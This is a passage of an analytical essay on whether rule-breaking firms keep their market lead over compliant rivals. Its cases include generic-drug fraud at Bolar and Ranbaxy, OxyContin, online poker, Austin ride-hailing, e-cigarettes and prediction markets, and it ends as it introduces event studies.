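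The act also rewards speed directly. The first company whose application challenges a patent on the brand-name drug can earn 180 days of exclusivity, during which the FDA may not approve later applications that also challenge a patent. Eban (2013) reports in *Dirty medicine*, an investigation for *Fortune*, that the first generic can sell for up to 80 percent of the brand's price in those months and that the price falls to about 5 percent once other generics arrive. Executives used to camp in the FDA's parking lot to file first. So many companies filed at once that the agency had to publish *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003).

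The law makes a six-month head start valuable here, though it would probably decide little in most markets. The first applicant still does not have a monopoly, because the brand company can license its own drug for sale under a generic label, as an "authorised generic". In 2009 the FTC found that this competition cut the first applicant's revenue during the exclusivity by 47 to 51 percent on average. According to the FDA, the 180 days start only when the first applicant begins selling, not when it wins approval. If that company cannot sell, later applicants may have to wait as well.

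### The generic drug scandal

The FDA rarely granted this exclusivity in the 1980s, but the first approval was valuable anyway. Mylan Laboratories, a generic drug maker based in Pittsburgh, said in a lawsuit against its competitors that the first company to win approval fills pharmacies' shelves while nobody else can, and usually keeps a fairly large share of the market if it matches the prices of later entrants. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland summarises this account in *Mylan Laboratories, Inc. v. AKZO, NV* (1991).

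Mylan had a reason to exaggerate because it was claiming damages, but sales of one drug fit its account. Bolar Pharmaceutical won approval for a copy of Dyazide, a drug for high blood pressure, in August 1987. From February 1988 to April 1989, Bolar sold more than $65 million of the drug, while a competitor, Vitarine, sold a little over $10 million of its own copy, according to the Justice Department's *Two Drug Manufacturers and Their Presidents Charged with Fixing Price* (1992).

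Bolar had won its approval by fraud. It put the contents of Dyazide capsules into its own capsule shells, so the laboratory hired to compare the two drugs was comparing Dyazide with itself. The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that two days before an FDA inspection in June 1989, a Bolar executive persuaded a laboratory official to let the company replace the stored samples. Bolar also kept a second set of manufacturing records to show inspectors, according to the Justice Department's *Circa Pharmaceuticals Pays U.S. $2.7 Million to Resolve Liability* (1996). Vitarine had also disguised Dyazide as its own product, along with five other brand-name drugs.

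Other companies bribed FDA employees to move their applications up the queue. An FDA employee also sold companies their competitors' confidential formulas. A former FDA official, writing for the advisory firm Lachman Consultants, remembers factories with secret manufacturing rooms behind false walls.

Mylan noticed that some competitors were getting approvals suspiciously fast. Companies complained, but the FDA would not investigate without proof. In 1987 Mylan hired a private detective, who searched the household rubbish of Charles Chang, a supervisor in the FDA's generic drug division. The detective found evidence that Chang had accepted furniture and a free trip from American Therapeutics, according to the Associated Press's *Generic Drug Industry Still Facing Fallout Of Probe* (1992).

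The federal investigation that followed lasted years. Lachman Consultants counts 22 convicted companies, 70 convicted individuals and more than $50 million in fines. Companies withdrew hundreds of applications. In October 1992 a financial analyst told the Associated Press that about a fifth of the industry had disappeared, though some of those firms had done nothing wrong and could not cope with the slower, stricter approvals after the scandal.

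### What became of the companies

Bolar stopped making and selling all its drugs in February 1990. The next year it pleaded guilty, paid a $10 million fine and agreed to withdraw nearly all its approved generics. Its fines eventually came to $13.7 million, about a tenth of the $140 million it had taken in from generic Dyazide alone. It paid far more in damages to customers and others. According to the *Form 10-K* (1995) of Circa Pharmaceuticals, as Bolar had been renamed, the company put its total costs at over $76 million when it sued two former executives.

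The FDA cleared the company to operate normally in April 1993, and its next approval came in November 1994, for a diabetes drug that another firm was already allowed to copy. Bolar had no lead left by then, but it still owned half of Somerset, a small company that it and Mylan had agreed to buy for $33.5 million in June 1989, a few months before Bolar collapsed (Citeline's *Somerset Eldepryl June 5 Approval Clears Way for Mylan/Bolar Acquisition*). Somerset sold a new drug for Parkinson's disease, and Bolar's half earned it $25 million in 1994. In March 1995, when outside shareholders' stock was worth about $357 million, Circa agreed to merge with Watson, a larger generic maker. The shareholders did fairly well in the end because of the Parkinson's drug, which had nothing to do with the fraud.

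Vitarine paid a $2 million fine, and its former head of research went to prison for 27 months. Par Pharmaceutical and its subsidiary Quad paid the first corporate fines for bribing reviewers, $400,400 in all. The judge said he wanted other firms to know that the two would "receive no advantage" from their crimes (Pink Sheet's *Par/Quad Fined Over $400,000 for Illegal Gratuities Paid by Former Execs*). Par later paid another $2.5 million for ten felony counts and closed Quad. Par recovered, and the drug company Endo bought it for about $8 billion in 2015, long after its original products had stopped being important to its business.

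Mylan fits the definition of a compliant successor quite well. In the year to March 1998 it earned $100.7 million on revenue of $555.4 million, according to the FTC (1998), which ranked it as the country's second-largest generic maker. It was already a strong competitor, so it might have grown as much without the scandal. It also struggled to win damages from the offenders. It sought at least $200 million, but a judge ruled in 1991 that antitrust law does not cover companies that bribe officials to win a government decision. Another judge dismissed the whole case the next year, but an appeals court later revived the racketeering claims (Casemine's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Multi-Pattern RICO Claims in Pharmaceutical Conspiracy Case*).

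The FTC's 1998 figures come from a complaint that accused Mylan of monopolising two anti-anxiety drugs by tying up the supply of their ingredients and then raising prices steeply. Mylan agreed in 2000 to pay more than $100 million. It had obeyed the approval rules that its competitors broke, but it was not especially law-abiding in general.

### Ranbaxy and generic Lipitor

The FDA tightened its rules after the scandal. Applicants had to make three large trial batches, undergo an inspection and hire an independent company to test bioequivalence. Congress passed the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, which allowed the FDA to bar corrupt companies from applying. The encyclopedia entry *Generic Drug Enforcement Act* reports that the agency did not use the law to bar any generic company in its first 15 years.

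Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker, got around the new rules. In August 2004 its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked an engineer, Dinesh Thakur, to compare the company's test results with what it had told regulators. Thakur's team found that Ranbaxy had fully tested only eight of the 163 products it had sold in Brazil since 2000. Kumar then told directors that more than 200 products in over 40 countries relied partly on fabricated data. He proposed withdrawing them and informing the regulators. The directors said nothing, and he resigned within two days. Thakur left in 2005 and reported what he knew to the FDA.

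Former employees told Eban that Ranbaxy tested small research batches, which are cheaper and easier to control, and sometimes presented them to the US FDA as the large batches the rules required. It also used brand-name drugs in place of its own in some bioequivalence tests, much as Bolar had. These shortcuts let it file sooner, which a company needs to do if the first to file wins.

Ranbaxy was the first to challenge the patents on Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug and the best-selling medicine in the world. The two companies settled in 2008, allowing Ranbaxy to sell its copy from 30 November 2011 and keep its 180 days of exclusivity (Knobbe Martens' *Ranbaxy and Pfizer Settle Lipitor Litigation Worldwide*). Later that year the FDA blocked imports of 30 products from two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants. In 2009 it stopped reviewing applications from one of the plants until the company proved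 its data were true.

If the FDA had rejected the Lipitor application, Ranbaxy would have lost the exclusivity. Analysts at BernsteinResearch considered rejection the least likely outcome, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Generic LIPITOR*. The agency instead let Ranbaxy switch production from a blacklisted Indian plant to an American one, on the grounds that it judges each plant separately. It announced the approval on the launch date, more than 14 hours after Watson, which had absorbed Bolar, said it was shipping an authorised generic (Citeline's *Generic Lipitor Era Dawns With Watson's Launch, Followed By Ranbaxy's Last-minute Approval*).

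Ranbaxy sold about $600 million of generic Lipitor during its six months of exclusivity. It had 55 percent of the market in that period and about 40 percent just afterwards, according to BioSpace's *Lipitor Clone Gets Ranbaxy Laboratories $600 Million*. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). It had set aside the full $500 million in December 2011, within weeks of launching the drug.

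Ranbaxy's sales during the six months of exclusivity therefore exceeded the penalty, but its profit may well have been smaller than the penalty, because it had to make the pills and had promised the Israeli company Teva an undisclosed part of the profits (Globes). The two sums also concern different conduct. Ranbaxy's plea covered drugs sold in 2005 and 2006 (IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million* (2013)), and nobody has shown that it faked its Lipitor application. The case does show that a company with a proven record of fraud could keep a place in the queue worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Eban judged Ranbaxy stronger in the United States in 2013 than before its troubles with the FDA began, although it had recalled millions of Lipitor pills in late 2012 after finding glass particles in some.

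The FDA blocked imports from two more of Ranbaxy's Indian plants, in September 2013 and January 2014. Ranbaxy was first in line to sell generic versions of Nexium, for heartburn, and Valcyte, an antiviral. In November 2014 the FDA withdrew the tentative approvals it had given both in 2008, saying it should never have granted them while the plants were breaking manufacturing rules. Other companies launched first, and Ranbaxy sued the FDA and lost.

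Ranbaxy's place in the queue also hurt careful competitors. The main patent on Novartis's blood-pressure drug Diovan expired in September 2012, but Ranbaxy held the first right to sell a generic version of the tablets and could not get approval until June 2014. Other generic makers had to wait, and patients and insurers kept paying brand prices for almost two years. A company can sometimes even sell its place. Ranbaxy made money from its exclusivity on a copy of the prostate drug Flomax although it had failed to get approval in time, according to Scrip's *Ranbaxy-Teva profit sharing for Lipitor generic*.

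The Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo spent $4.6 billion in 2008 for about two-thirds of Ranbaxy. The Indian company Sun Pharma agreed in April 2014 to buy all of Ranbaxy for $3.2 billion in shares and completed the purchase the next year. The biggest winners at first were Malvinder Singh, Ranbaxy's chief executive, and his brother, who sold their 34 percent to Daiichi for $2 billion three months before the import ban. In 2016 arbitrators in Singapore ordered them to pay Daiichi roughly $500 million, including interest, for concealing the seriousness of the investigations. Daiichi then had great difficulty collecting the money.

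### Rezulin and its successors

Warner-Lambert's Rezulin was the first of a new class of diabetes drugs that help the body respond to insulin. The FDA approved it in January 1997 after a review of about six months. In the trials, 1.9 percent of patients on Rezulin had liver enzymes at more than three times the normal limit, a warning sign of liver damage, compared with 0.6 percent of those on a placebo. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the company had told the FDA's outside advisers that the drug's effect on the liver was comparable to a placebo's. No court convicted Warner-Lambert of hiding the risk, so the claim that it cut corners is disputed and unproven.

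Patients began to suffer liver failure within months of Rezulin's launch. Glaxo Wellcome, which sold the drug in Britain, withdrew it there in December 1997. Warner-Lambert kept selling it in the United States for more than two years, adding stronger warnings and advice to test patients' livers. Sales totaled about $2.1 billion. In mid-1999, the FDA approved two drugs of the same class, Avandia and Actos, which seemed much easier on the liver. The availability of these alternatives made it easier to withdraw Rezulin, which the FDA asked Warner-Lambert to do in March 2000.

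Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, mainly to get Lipitor, and later set aside nearly $1 billion for claims by Rezulin patients. Rezulin lost its whole market, and perhaps half of its sales revenue went to compensation and legal costs.

Avandia, made by the company now called GSK, had worldwide sales of about $3 billion a year by 2006. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials and found 43 percent higher odds of a heart attack among patients taking the drug. Sales collapsed, and in 2010 European regulators suspended Avandia and the FDA severely restricted it. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after experts re-examined a large trial and found no increase in heart attack risk. But GSK had pleaded guilty in 2012 to failing to report some safety data on Avandia, as part of a $3 billion settlement that mostly concerned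 other drugs.

Actos did better and led the class until generic copies arrived in 2012. Its maker, Takeda, agreed in 2015 to pay about $2.4 billion to patients who said the drug had given them bladder cancer, without admitting liability. Rezulin's place went partly to Avandia, whose maker later admitted breaking a safety-reporting rule. Avandia's early success and later fall also make it hard to say that companies won this market by being cautious. The companies that took Warner-Lambert's place benefited from having less toxic molecules, which is mostly a matter of chemistry.

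### OxyContin

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996. The pill releases oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, over about 12 hours. The FDA had approved a label stating that this slow release "is believed to reduce" the risk of abuse, although Purdue had not tested this in trials. Purdue's sales staff went further and told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids. But crushing a pill released the whole dose at once. Sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to about $1.1 billion in 2000.

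In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to marketing OxyContin fraudulently. It and three executives agreed to pay $634.5 million. Because the affiliate was the company convicted, government health programmes could keep buying from Purdue Pharma. OxyContin kept its lead after the plea, and its sales reached roughly $3 billion in 2010. At that rate, the whole penalty equalled about 11 weeks of sales. Some of the growth came because Purdue had won back its patent protection in court and generic makers had left the market.

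Purdue replaced the original OxyContin pill in 2010 with one that is harder to crush. In 2013 the FDA decided that the original was too easy to abuse and refused to approve copies of it. This was a reasonable safety decision, but it also protected Purdue's new pill from competition with cheap copies of the old one.

Much later, in September 2019, Purdue filed for bankruptcy, facing thousands of lawsuits from states, cities and victims' families. In 2020 it pleaded guilty again, this time to crimes committed mostly since the first plea. A plan to settle the lawsuits would have protected the Sacklers from further suits, although they were not bankrupt themselves. The Supreme Court rejected the plan in June 2024, ruling that a court cannot impose such protection on victims who do not agree to it. Bankruptcy judges were still dealing with the ruling in September 2026, according to Law360's *Purdue,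 Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*.

In November 2025 a judge approved a replacement plan for Purdue worth about $7.4 billion. The Sacklers are to give up the company and pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years, and the plan protects them only against claimants who consent. A new business, Knoa Pharma, takes over Purdue's operations and has to spend its profits on reducing the harm from opioids. Purdue expected the handover in spring 2026.

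According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the Sacklers withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue in the decade or so before its bankruptcy, and nearly half of that went to taxes. The settlement is therefore about as large as what the family kept from those years. But they have had the use of the money for a long time, and payments spread over 15 years cost them less than the headline figure. Many of the people who died never had a prescription. Payments to the states do not make up for this harm to third parties, most of which occurred before the family paid anything.

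### What approval stopped and what it missed

The FDA or the company took the drug off the market in two of these cases, and the drug stayed on sale in the other two. Whether a drug stayed on sale affected the firm's lead more than the size of the fine did. The amounts below cover different periods and types of claim, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Company and drug | Sales of the drug | Cost to the company | What happened to the drug |
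|---|---|---|---|
| Bolar, generic Dyazide | $140 million in two and a half years | Over $76 million, for several drugs | Left the market in 1990 |
| Warner-Lambert, Rezulin | About $2.1 billion in three years | Nearly $1 billion, set aside by Pfizer | Left the market in 2000 |
| Ranbaxy, generic Lipitor | About $600 million in six months | $500 million, for other drugs | Stayed on sale |
| Purdue, OxyContin | About $3 billion in 2010 alone | $634.5 million in 2007 | Stayed on sale |

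Requiring approval in advance did stop one kind of corner cutting. None of these companies started selling a drug in the United States without approval, the way Lyft had started carrying passengers. No pharmacy or insurer would have dealt with a company that tried. Ranbaxy's conduct abroad suggests that the requirement also improved testing. Thakur learned from a colleague that the company cut the most corners where regulators were weakest, and that in several countries it had made up all of its data.

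The approval process could not check whether a firm's data were true. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drug office for ten years, told Eban that the system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant". In 2009 American regulators inspected 40 percent of domestic drug plants but only 11 percent of foreign ones, and the foreign plants could get weeks of notice. Inspectors gave Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib a clean report in December 2004. When they returned in February 2006, after Thakur had told them where to look, they found that staff routinely threw away raw data. Outside laboratories were not much protection either. Bolar had corrupted the one it hired, and the Indian contractor that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs had produced identical results for different patients.

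Mylan, a competitor that was losing sales, exposed one of the generic frauds. Thakur, an insider acting on conscience, exposed the other, at Ranbaxy. He later received more than $48 million as a whistleblower, but he did not know a reward existed when he first wrote to the FDA. A competitor can notice when rivals win approvals too quickly, because it knows how long the work takes. It is less able to notice false data in a file that only the FDA can see, and Ranbaxy's competitors did not expose its fraud.

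Purdue, by contrast, cut corners after approval. FDA reviewers had evaluated its pill on the assumption that patients would swallow it whole, and they had little control over what doctors would come to believe from thousands of sales visits. Approval requirements work best against dangers that a trial can reveal before launch and that the applicant cannot hide. They do much less to prevent harm that depends on how a company sells the product or how people misuse it.

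## Natural experiments: rivals that answered the same rule differently

Purdue and Ranbaxy sold different drugs to different customers, so comparing them cannot show what either would have earned by obeying the law. A fairer comparison needs rivals in one market that faced the same rule at the same time and responded differently. In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control exposes similar firms or places to different conditions. Online poker, ride-hailing in Austin, e-cigarettes and prediction markets are all fairly close to natural experiments. But the firms in each case chose their own response, and those that obeyed may have been different to begin with.

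### Online poker

PartyPoker was the largest poker site in the world in 2005. Its owner, PartyGaming, operated from Gibraltar and took a small cut of most pots. PartyGaming estimated in its *Annual report 2005* that it earned about 41 percent of the world's revenue from ordinary online tables that December, more than three times as much as its nearest competitor. Americans supplied 84 percent of PartyGaming's revenue.

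In October 2006 the United States made it a federal crime for gambling businesses to accept most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets. PokerStars, a rival based on the Isle of Man, relied on lawyers who thought the law did not cover poker, while the Justice Department publicly said it did, according to ICIJ's *The End Of Elusion For PokerStars*, an investigation based partly on leaked emails.

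PartyGaming stopped serving Americans on the day the act became law. 888, another gambling company listed on the London Stock Exchange, gave up 55 percent of its business, according to its *Final Results*. PokerStars, Full Tilt, Absolute Poker, UltimateBet and Bodog announced that they would stay (Shulman 2006, *Some Poker Sites Announce, 'We're Staying!' While Others Close Their Doors*).

Ownership largely explains which companies left. Rose (2010), in *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S*, notes that all the publicly traded companies withdrew and that the large sites that stayed were privately owned. A private owner can decide alone to risk prosecution, while a listed company's directors must answer to outside shareholders. So the comparison is partly between private and listed companies, and the private ones might have grown faster under any law.

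PartyPoker lost far more American visitors than its rivals gained. By Nielsen's estimates, published in MediaPost (2006), PartyPoker's American audience fell from about 7.5 million in September to 2.5 million in October. Full Tilt's grew from 439,000 to 623,000, and PokerStars' shrank by 18 percent. Many casual visitors probably stopped visiting poker sites altogether.

The change in market share took longer and was much larger. *The Online Poker Database of the University of Hamburg* (Fiedler 2012) reproduces worldwide player counts from the tracking site PokerScout. The 2005 figures below come from PartyGaming's estimate and measure revenue, so they are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

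| Date | PartyPoker | PokerStars | Full Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 41% | Under 14% | Under 14% |
| June 2009 | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| May 2010 | 6% | 40% | 20% |

Leaving America accounts for most of PartyPoker's fall. Players elsewhere supplied about 16 percent of its poker revenue in 2005, which amounted to about 7 percent of the world market. Its share in 2010 was 6 percent. But PartyGaming's *Final Results* (2007) reported that the market was growing much faster abroad than in America, so PartyPoker should have ended with more than 7 percent if it had kept pace abroad. It evidently lost ground there too. Poker players want a site with plenty of opponents at every hour, and the sites that kept their American players could offer more opponents.

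Some of the poker sites that stayed in America still lost players. Card Player's *Poker Stars Experiences Record Growth in 2008* reported that the number of players rose that year by 65 percent at PokerStars and 39 percent at Full Tilt, but fell by 34 percent at Bodog and by 30 percent at the network that ran Absolute Poker and UltimateBet, where a cheating scandal had driven some players away. It fell by 26 percent at PartyPoker, which had left America.

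In April 2011 American prosecutors charged eleven people, froze accounts around the world and forced the poker sites out of the country. They alleged that the companies had disguised gambling payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. PokerStars and Full Tilt together had just under 80 percent of the market at the time, according to EGR North America, a trade magazine. That figure probably covers only American play, since the two had about 60 percent of players worldwide a year earlier.

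The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement Of Money Laundering And Forfeiture* (2012) reports that PokerStars agreed to give up $547 million to the government and to repay about $184 million that Full Tilt owed to players outside the United States. PokerStars admitted no wrongdoing, received Full Tilt's assets and promised to stay out of America until the law allowed it to return. Full Tilt lost virtually everything. In March 2011 it had owed its players about $390 million with only about $60 million in the bank, and it had used players' money to help pay its owners more than $400 million. Absolute Poker agreed to give up all its assets.

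In June 2014 the Canadian company Amaya announced that it would buy PokerStars' parent for $4.9 billion (Amaya, 2014). Mark Scheinberg, the founder's son, received $3.7 billion for a stake, more than 70 times the $50 million that ICIJ reports he paid in a separate settlement. The founder, Isai Scheinberg, pleaded guilty years later to running an illegal gambling business. Brush (2020), in *PokerStars Founder Avoids More Jail Time After Plea*, reports that a judge fined him $30,000 and gave him no further jail time.

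The $731 million equalled about 15 percent of the sale price, so PokerStars kept most of its value even without America. EGR North America put PokerStars' market share at 42 percent in 2012, a year after it lost its American players. The company had earlier said, according to Card Player, that less than half of its business came from the United States. Serving Americans for years had helped PokerStars build a worldwide pool of players, and prosecutors could not take away those outside the United States.

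In 2009 PartyGaming paid $105 million to settle claims about its American business before the 2006 act. It believed that if America legalised poker, only companies that had left would get licences. It was partly right, because PartyPoker was there when New Jersey opened its market in November 2013, while PokerStars had to wait until 2015 for approval. But the state's market was small. PartyGaming had merged with a competitor, bwin, in 2011, and another gambling group bought the combined company for only about £1.1 billion in 2016.

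### Austin without Uber and Lyft

Austin's city council required ride-hailing companies to check drivers' fingerprints against criminal records. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to overturn the rule, lost it in May 2016, and stopped operating in the city days later. Uber could have complied. It was still operating under a fingerprint rule in Houston, The Texas Tribune (2016) reported, although it was threatening to leave there too.

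The two companies broke no rule by leaving, so Austin is a test of whether firms that obey a rule can keep the customers they gained while the rule kept stronger rivals away.

Within weeks other services were carrying passengers with fingerprinted drivers. The largest were RideAustin, a non-profit founded by local technology executives, and Fasten, a company from Boston. In *Top 5 things we learned from our first million RideAustin rideshare trips*, Tryba and Goldenberg, who ran RideAustin, put Austin's rides at 125,000 a week before Uber and Lyft left. In January 2017 Austin's residents took about 480,000 rides, or about 108,000 a week, according to Xconomy's *Uber, Lyft Return to Austin With Tech Edge, But Upstarts Grew Roots* (2017). RideAustin and Fasten each said it had about half the market.

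Those figures suggest that the newcomers replaced most of the lost service within eight months, but a late-2016 survey of former Uber and Lyft customers suggests a smaller recovery. The Texas Tribune's *Ride-hailing nonprofit struggles to survive in Austin* (2017) reports that only 40 percent of respondents had moved to another app, and Axios' *What Minneapolis can learn from Uber and Lyft's year-long exit in Austin* adds that those who moved took half as many trips as before. The survey left out new customers, which could explain some of the difference, and it recruited people online, who may not have been typical. The trip counts are probably the better guide to how much business the new services had, and the survey to how many people missed the old ones.

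On 29 May 2017 the governor of Texas signed a state law that overrode Austin's rule, and Uber and Lyft returned the same day. RideAustin's weekly rides fell from 59,000 in the week before to 26,000 in the first week of competition and 22,000 in the second, a total drop of 63 percent. Its chief executive, Andy Tryba, blamed part of the drop on University of Texas students leaving for the summer.

The students' absence cannot explain much of the decline. The university's spring term ends in mid-May, so many of them had probably left before the week with 59,000 rides. They were also back by the following spring, when RideAustin was averaging 10,000 to 15,000 rides a week, according to Government Technology's *Can Austin’s Homegrown Ride-Share App Compete with Uber, Lyft*, 75 to 83 percent fewer than in May 2017. RideAustin also halved its staff and spent less on marketing, which may have caused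 some of the later decline, but it made those cuts because customers had already left.

In the two weeks when RideAustin's rides fell by 63 percent, the number of people driving for it fell by only 21 percent, so a shortage of drivers did not cause the loss of customers.

Tryba blamed Uber's and Lyft's better-known brands and their discounts. A local critic argued in Austin Startups' *The Austin Ride-Hail Chronicles* that passengers cared most about reliability. RideAustin's and Fasten's apps had both crashed in March 2017 during South by Southwest, the city's biggest festival. The critic also found that Uber and Lyft were charging several times their normal fares on weekend nights, while the local apps charged little extra. Those prices, though from only a few nights in June, suggest that many people wanted the returning services even when they cost more.

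The loss could have been partly predicted from the survey. *Inferred Switching Behavior in Response to Re-entry of Uber and Lyft* (Di, Fabusuyi and colleagues, 2019) covers 184 respondents who had moved to other apps. Ninety of them, or 49 percent, rated Uber or Lyft as better, and the researchers assumed that these people would switch back. RideAustin lost 56 percent of its rides in the first week after Uber and Lyft returned. The sample is small, and the study's figure is a share of customers while RideAustin's is a share of rides, but customers seem to have been at least as ready to leave as their answers implied.

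RideAustin and Fasten said they would continue fingerprinting new drivers, but this did not keep passengers from leaving. Fare, another newcomer, closed about a week after Uber and Lyft returned. Fasten closed in March 2018, saying it could not compete with the two companies, KVUE reported. RideAustin lasted until the pandemic.

One year may have been too short for a new company to build a reliable service. Uber and Lyft also had far more money, and many Austin residents had used their apps before. If the rule had lasted ten years, RideAustin might have become harder to displace.

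### E-cigarettes

In the United States, nobody may legally market a new e-cigarette without an FDA order finding it appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA enforced this rule gradually, letting companies keep selling existing products while it reviewed their applications. When it ordered fruit-flavoured cartridges off the market in early 2020, it did not include disposable devices.

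Juul was the early leader in e-cigarettes, with about three-quarters of tracked sales in 2018. Its devices were small and high in nicotine, and many teenagers took them up. The company withdrew its fruit flavours under pressure and later agreed to pay more than $2 billion to settle claims that it had marketed to minors, without admitting wrongdoing. Vuse, which belongs to the tobacco company Reynolds American, overtook Juul in 2022.

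Vuse can only loosely be called a compliant successor to Juul. In 2021 it became the first brand to win FDA authorisation for an e-cigarette, and it did not have Juul's record with teenagers. But when the FDA refused to authorise the menthol pods of its best-selling model in 2023, Reynolds went to court and kept selling them.

Both brands then lost ground to unauthorised disposables. Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal* reports that sales of disposables rose from 4.1 million units in February 2020 to 12.5 million in December 2024. *Regional variations and market share of FDA-authorised products* (Ganz, Lavake and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combined share of Vuse, Juul and NJOY in convenience-store sales fell from 68.3 percent in 2022 to 57.5 percent in 2024. Geek Bar, an unauthorised disposable from China, was the third-biggest brand in 2024,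 with 17.8 percent.

Geek Bar's 17.8 percent share is an average for all of 2024. The brand was growing quickly, so its share was probably larger by December. Convenience-store data also leave out vape shops and websites, where unauthorised products are common, so its share of all sales may have been higher than 17.8 percent throughout the year.

Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026), in *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, matched shop-scanner data against the FDA's list of 39 authorised products and estimated that unauthorised products made up 69.4 percent of spending. Unauthorised disposables accounted for about 41 percent of spending and unauthorised refill pods for about 28 percent. Many of the pods are probably menthol versions of established brands such as Vuse, whose makers applied for authorisation and are disputing the FDA's refusal. So the firms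 that never sought approval have about two-fifths of the tracked market, and somewhat more if vape shops are counted.

Authorised products seem to be recovering. Their share of sales rose from 3.3 percent in 2023 to 13.8 percent in 2024, according to Ganz and colleagues, and was 30.6 percent in the December 2025 estimate. The two studies cover different shops and measure sales differently, so part of the rise may not be real. Much of the rest happened because the FDA authorised products already on sale, including Vuse's main tobacco-flavoured pods in July 2024 and Juul's tobacco and menthol pods in July 2025. Sales of the same Juul pod would have counted as unauthorised before that decision and authorised after it.

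Legal sellers also offer fewer flavours. Fruit, sweet and other flavours besides tobacco and menthol made up 38.8 percent of spending in December 2025, and the FDA had authorised none of them. Comparing firms that obeyed the rule with firms that broke it therefore also means comparing different products, and disposables might have won many customers even if they had been legal.

The FDA has sent warning letters, fined sellers and helped to seize imports, but these actions have hurt particular brands more than the trade. In 2023 it ordered customs officers to stop imports of Elf Bar, then the leading disposable e-cigarette, and Geek Bar soon took much of Elf Bar's business. Ganz and colleagues describe manufacturers that introduce new brands often enough to stay ahead of regulators. Juul could not do that, because it had one famous name and an American headquarters.

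### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these contracts in the United States. Kalshi spent about two years seeking the CFTC's approval, received it in November 2020 and opened to the public in 2021. Polymarket opened in 2020 without registering and took bets in cryptocurrency. In January 2022 the CFTC fined it $1.4 million and ordered it to stop offering unregistered contracts to Americans. Polymarket blocked American users and continued to operate abroad.

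For the next three years Polymarket, which had broken the rule, was the more prominent company. Traders bet more than $3 billion on its contract for the 2024 presidential election. Kalshi had asked the CFTC for permission to offer election contracts, and the agency had refused. Kalshi sued, won in September 2024, and could begin offering them only about a month before the vote.

Both companies gained in 2025. Federal authorities dropped an investigation into whether Polymarket had kept serving Americans, and Polymarket bought a small licensed exchange for $112 million to get back into the country. That October the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket, at a valuation of about $8 billion. The 2022 fine was less than a thousandth of that valuation. Kalshi had started offering sports contracts and overtook Polymarket in trading that autumn.

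Rose's essay *Seven and One-Half Myths About Prediction Markets* gives figures of $40 billion for Kalshi and $11 billion for Polymarket, up from $1.1 billion for Polymarket in July 2025, less than a year earlier. These appear to be sums traded, though Rose does not give the period. If both figures cover the same period, Kalshi had nearly four-fifths of the two firms' combined trading by mid-2026.

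Other changes at the same time make it hard to credit Kalshi's apparent win to having asked permission. The Trump administration took a much friendlier view of prediction markets than its predecessor. Most of Kalshi's growth came from sports contracts, which several states consider unlicensed betting. Kalshi followed the federal rule that Polymarket broke and then relied on its federal licence to avoid state gambling laws, much as Uber used a favourable reading of one regulation to avoid another.

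### How far enforcement explains the results

The authorities restrained different rivals in each market, and the results follow the pattern of enforcement fairly well.

| Market | Whom the authorities restrained | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Online poker, 2006 to 2011 | Almost nobody, though listed companies left | The two strongest sites that stayed |
| Austin, 2016 to 2017 | Every ride-hailing company | Services that fingerprinted drivers, until the rule ended |
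| E-cigarettes since 2020 | Mainly established companies | Makers of unauthorised disposables |
| Prediction markets, 2022 to 2025 | Polymarket, but only in the United States | Kalshi at home, Polymarket abroad |

Poker and Austin provide the best evidence, because market positions changed soon after the rule did and the size of the change is known. PartyPoker's loss was roughly equal to the business it gave up, and RideAustin lost more than half its rides in the week the rule stopped protecting it. In prediction markets, too much changed at once to say how much the CFTC's order contributed.

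Enforcement against every competitor determined who could sell in a market, but it did not make customers loyal to the firms that obeyed. RideAustin's passengers left as soon as they had a choice. Its year of success depended on Uber and Lyft refusing to fingerprint their drivers. If the two companies had complied, as Uber did in Houston, they would probably have kept most of the market. Enforcing a rule against everyone removes the advantage of breaking it, but the strongest company may still win.

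Enforcement also has to come early to take away a firm's lead. American prosecutors eventually acted against all the large poker sites that had stayed in the American market, but by then PokerStars had so many players elsewhere that it remained the largest site after losing that market. Its owners gained more from the four and a half years between the law and the indictments than they paid in the settlement.

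## Event studies: what firms lose when they are caught

Economists use a method called the event study to estimate, from a listed company's share price, what misconduct costs it beyond its fines. PokerStars had no public shareholders when it settled with prosecutors, so there is no daily record of how the case affected its value.

### From a share price to a reputational penalty

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with any one company, so an event study first estimates how the share would have moved without the news. The usual estimate is

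expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share normally follows the market, and α is its normal return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from a long run of trading days before the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and researchers attribute it to the news.

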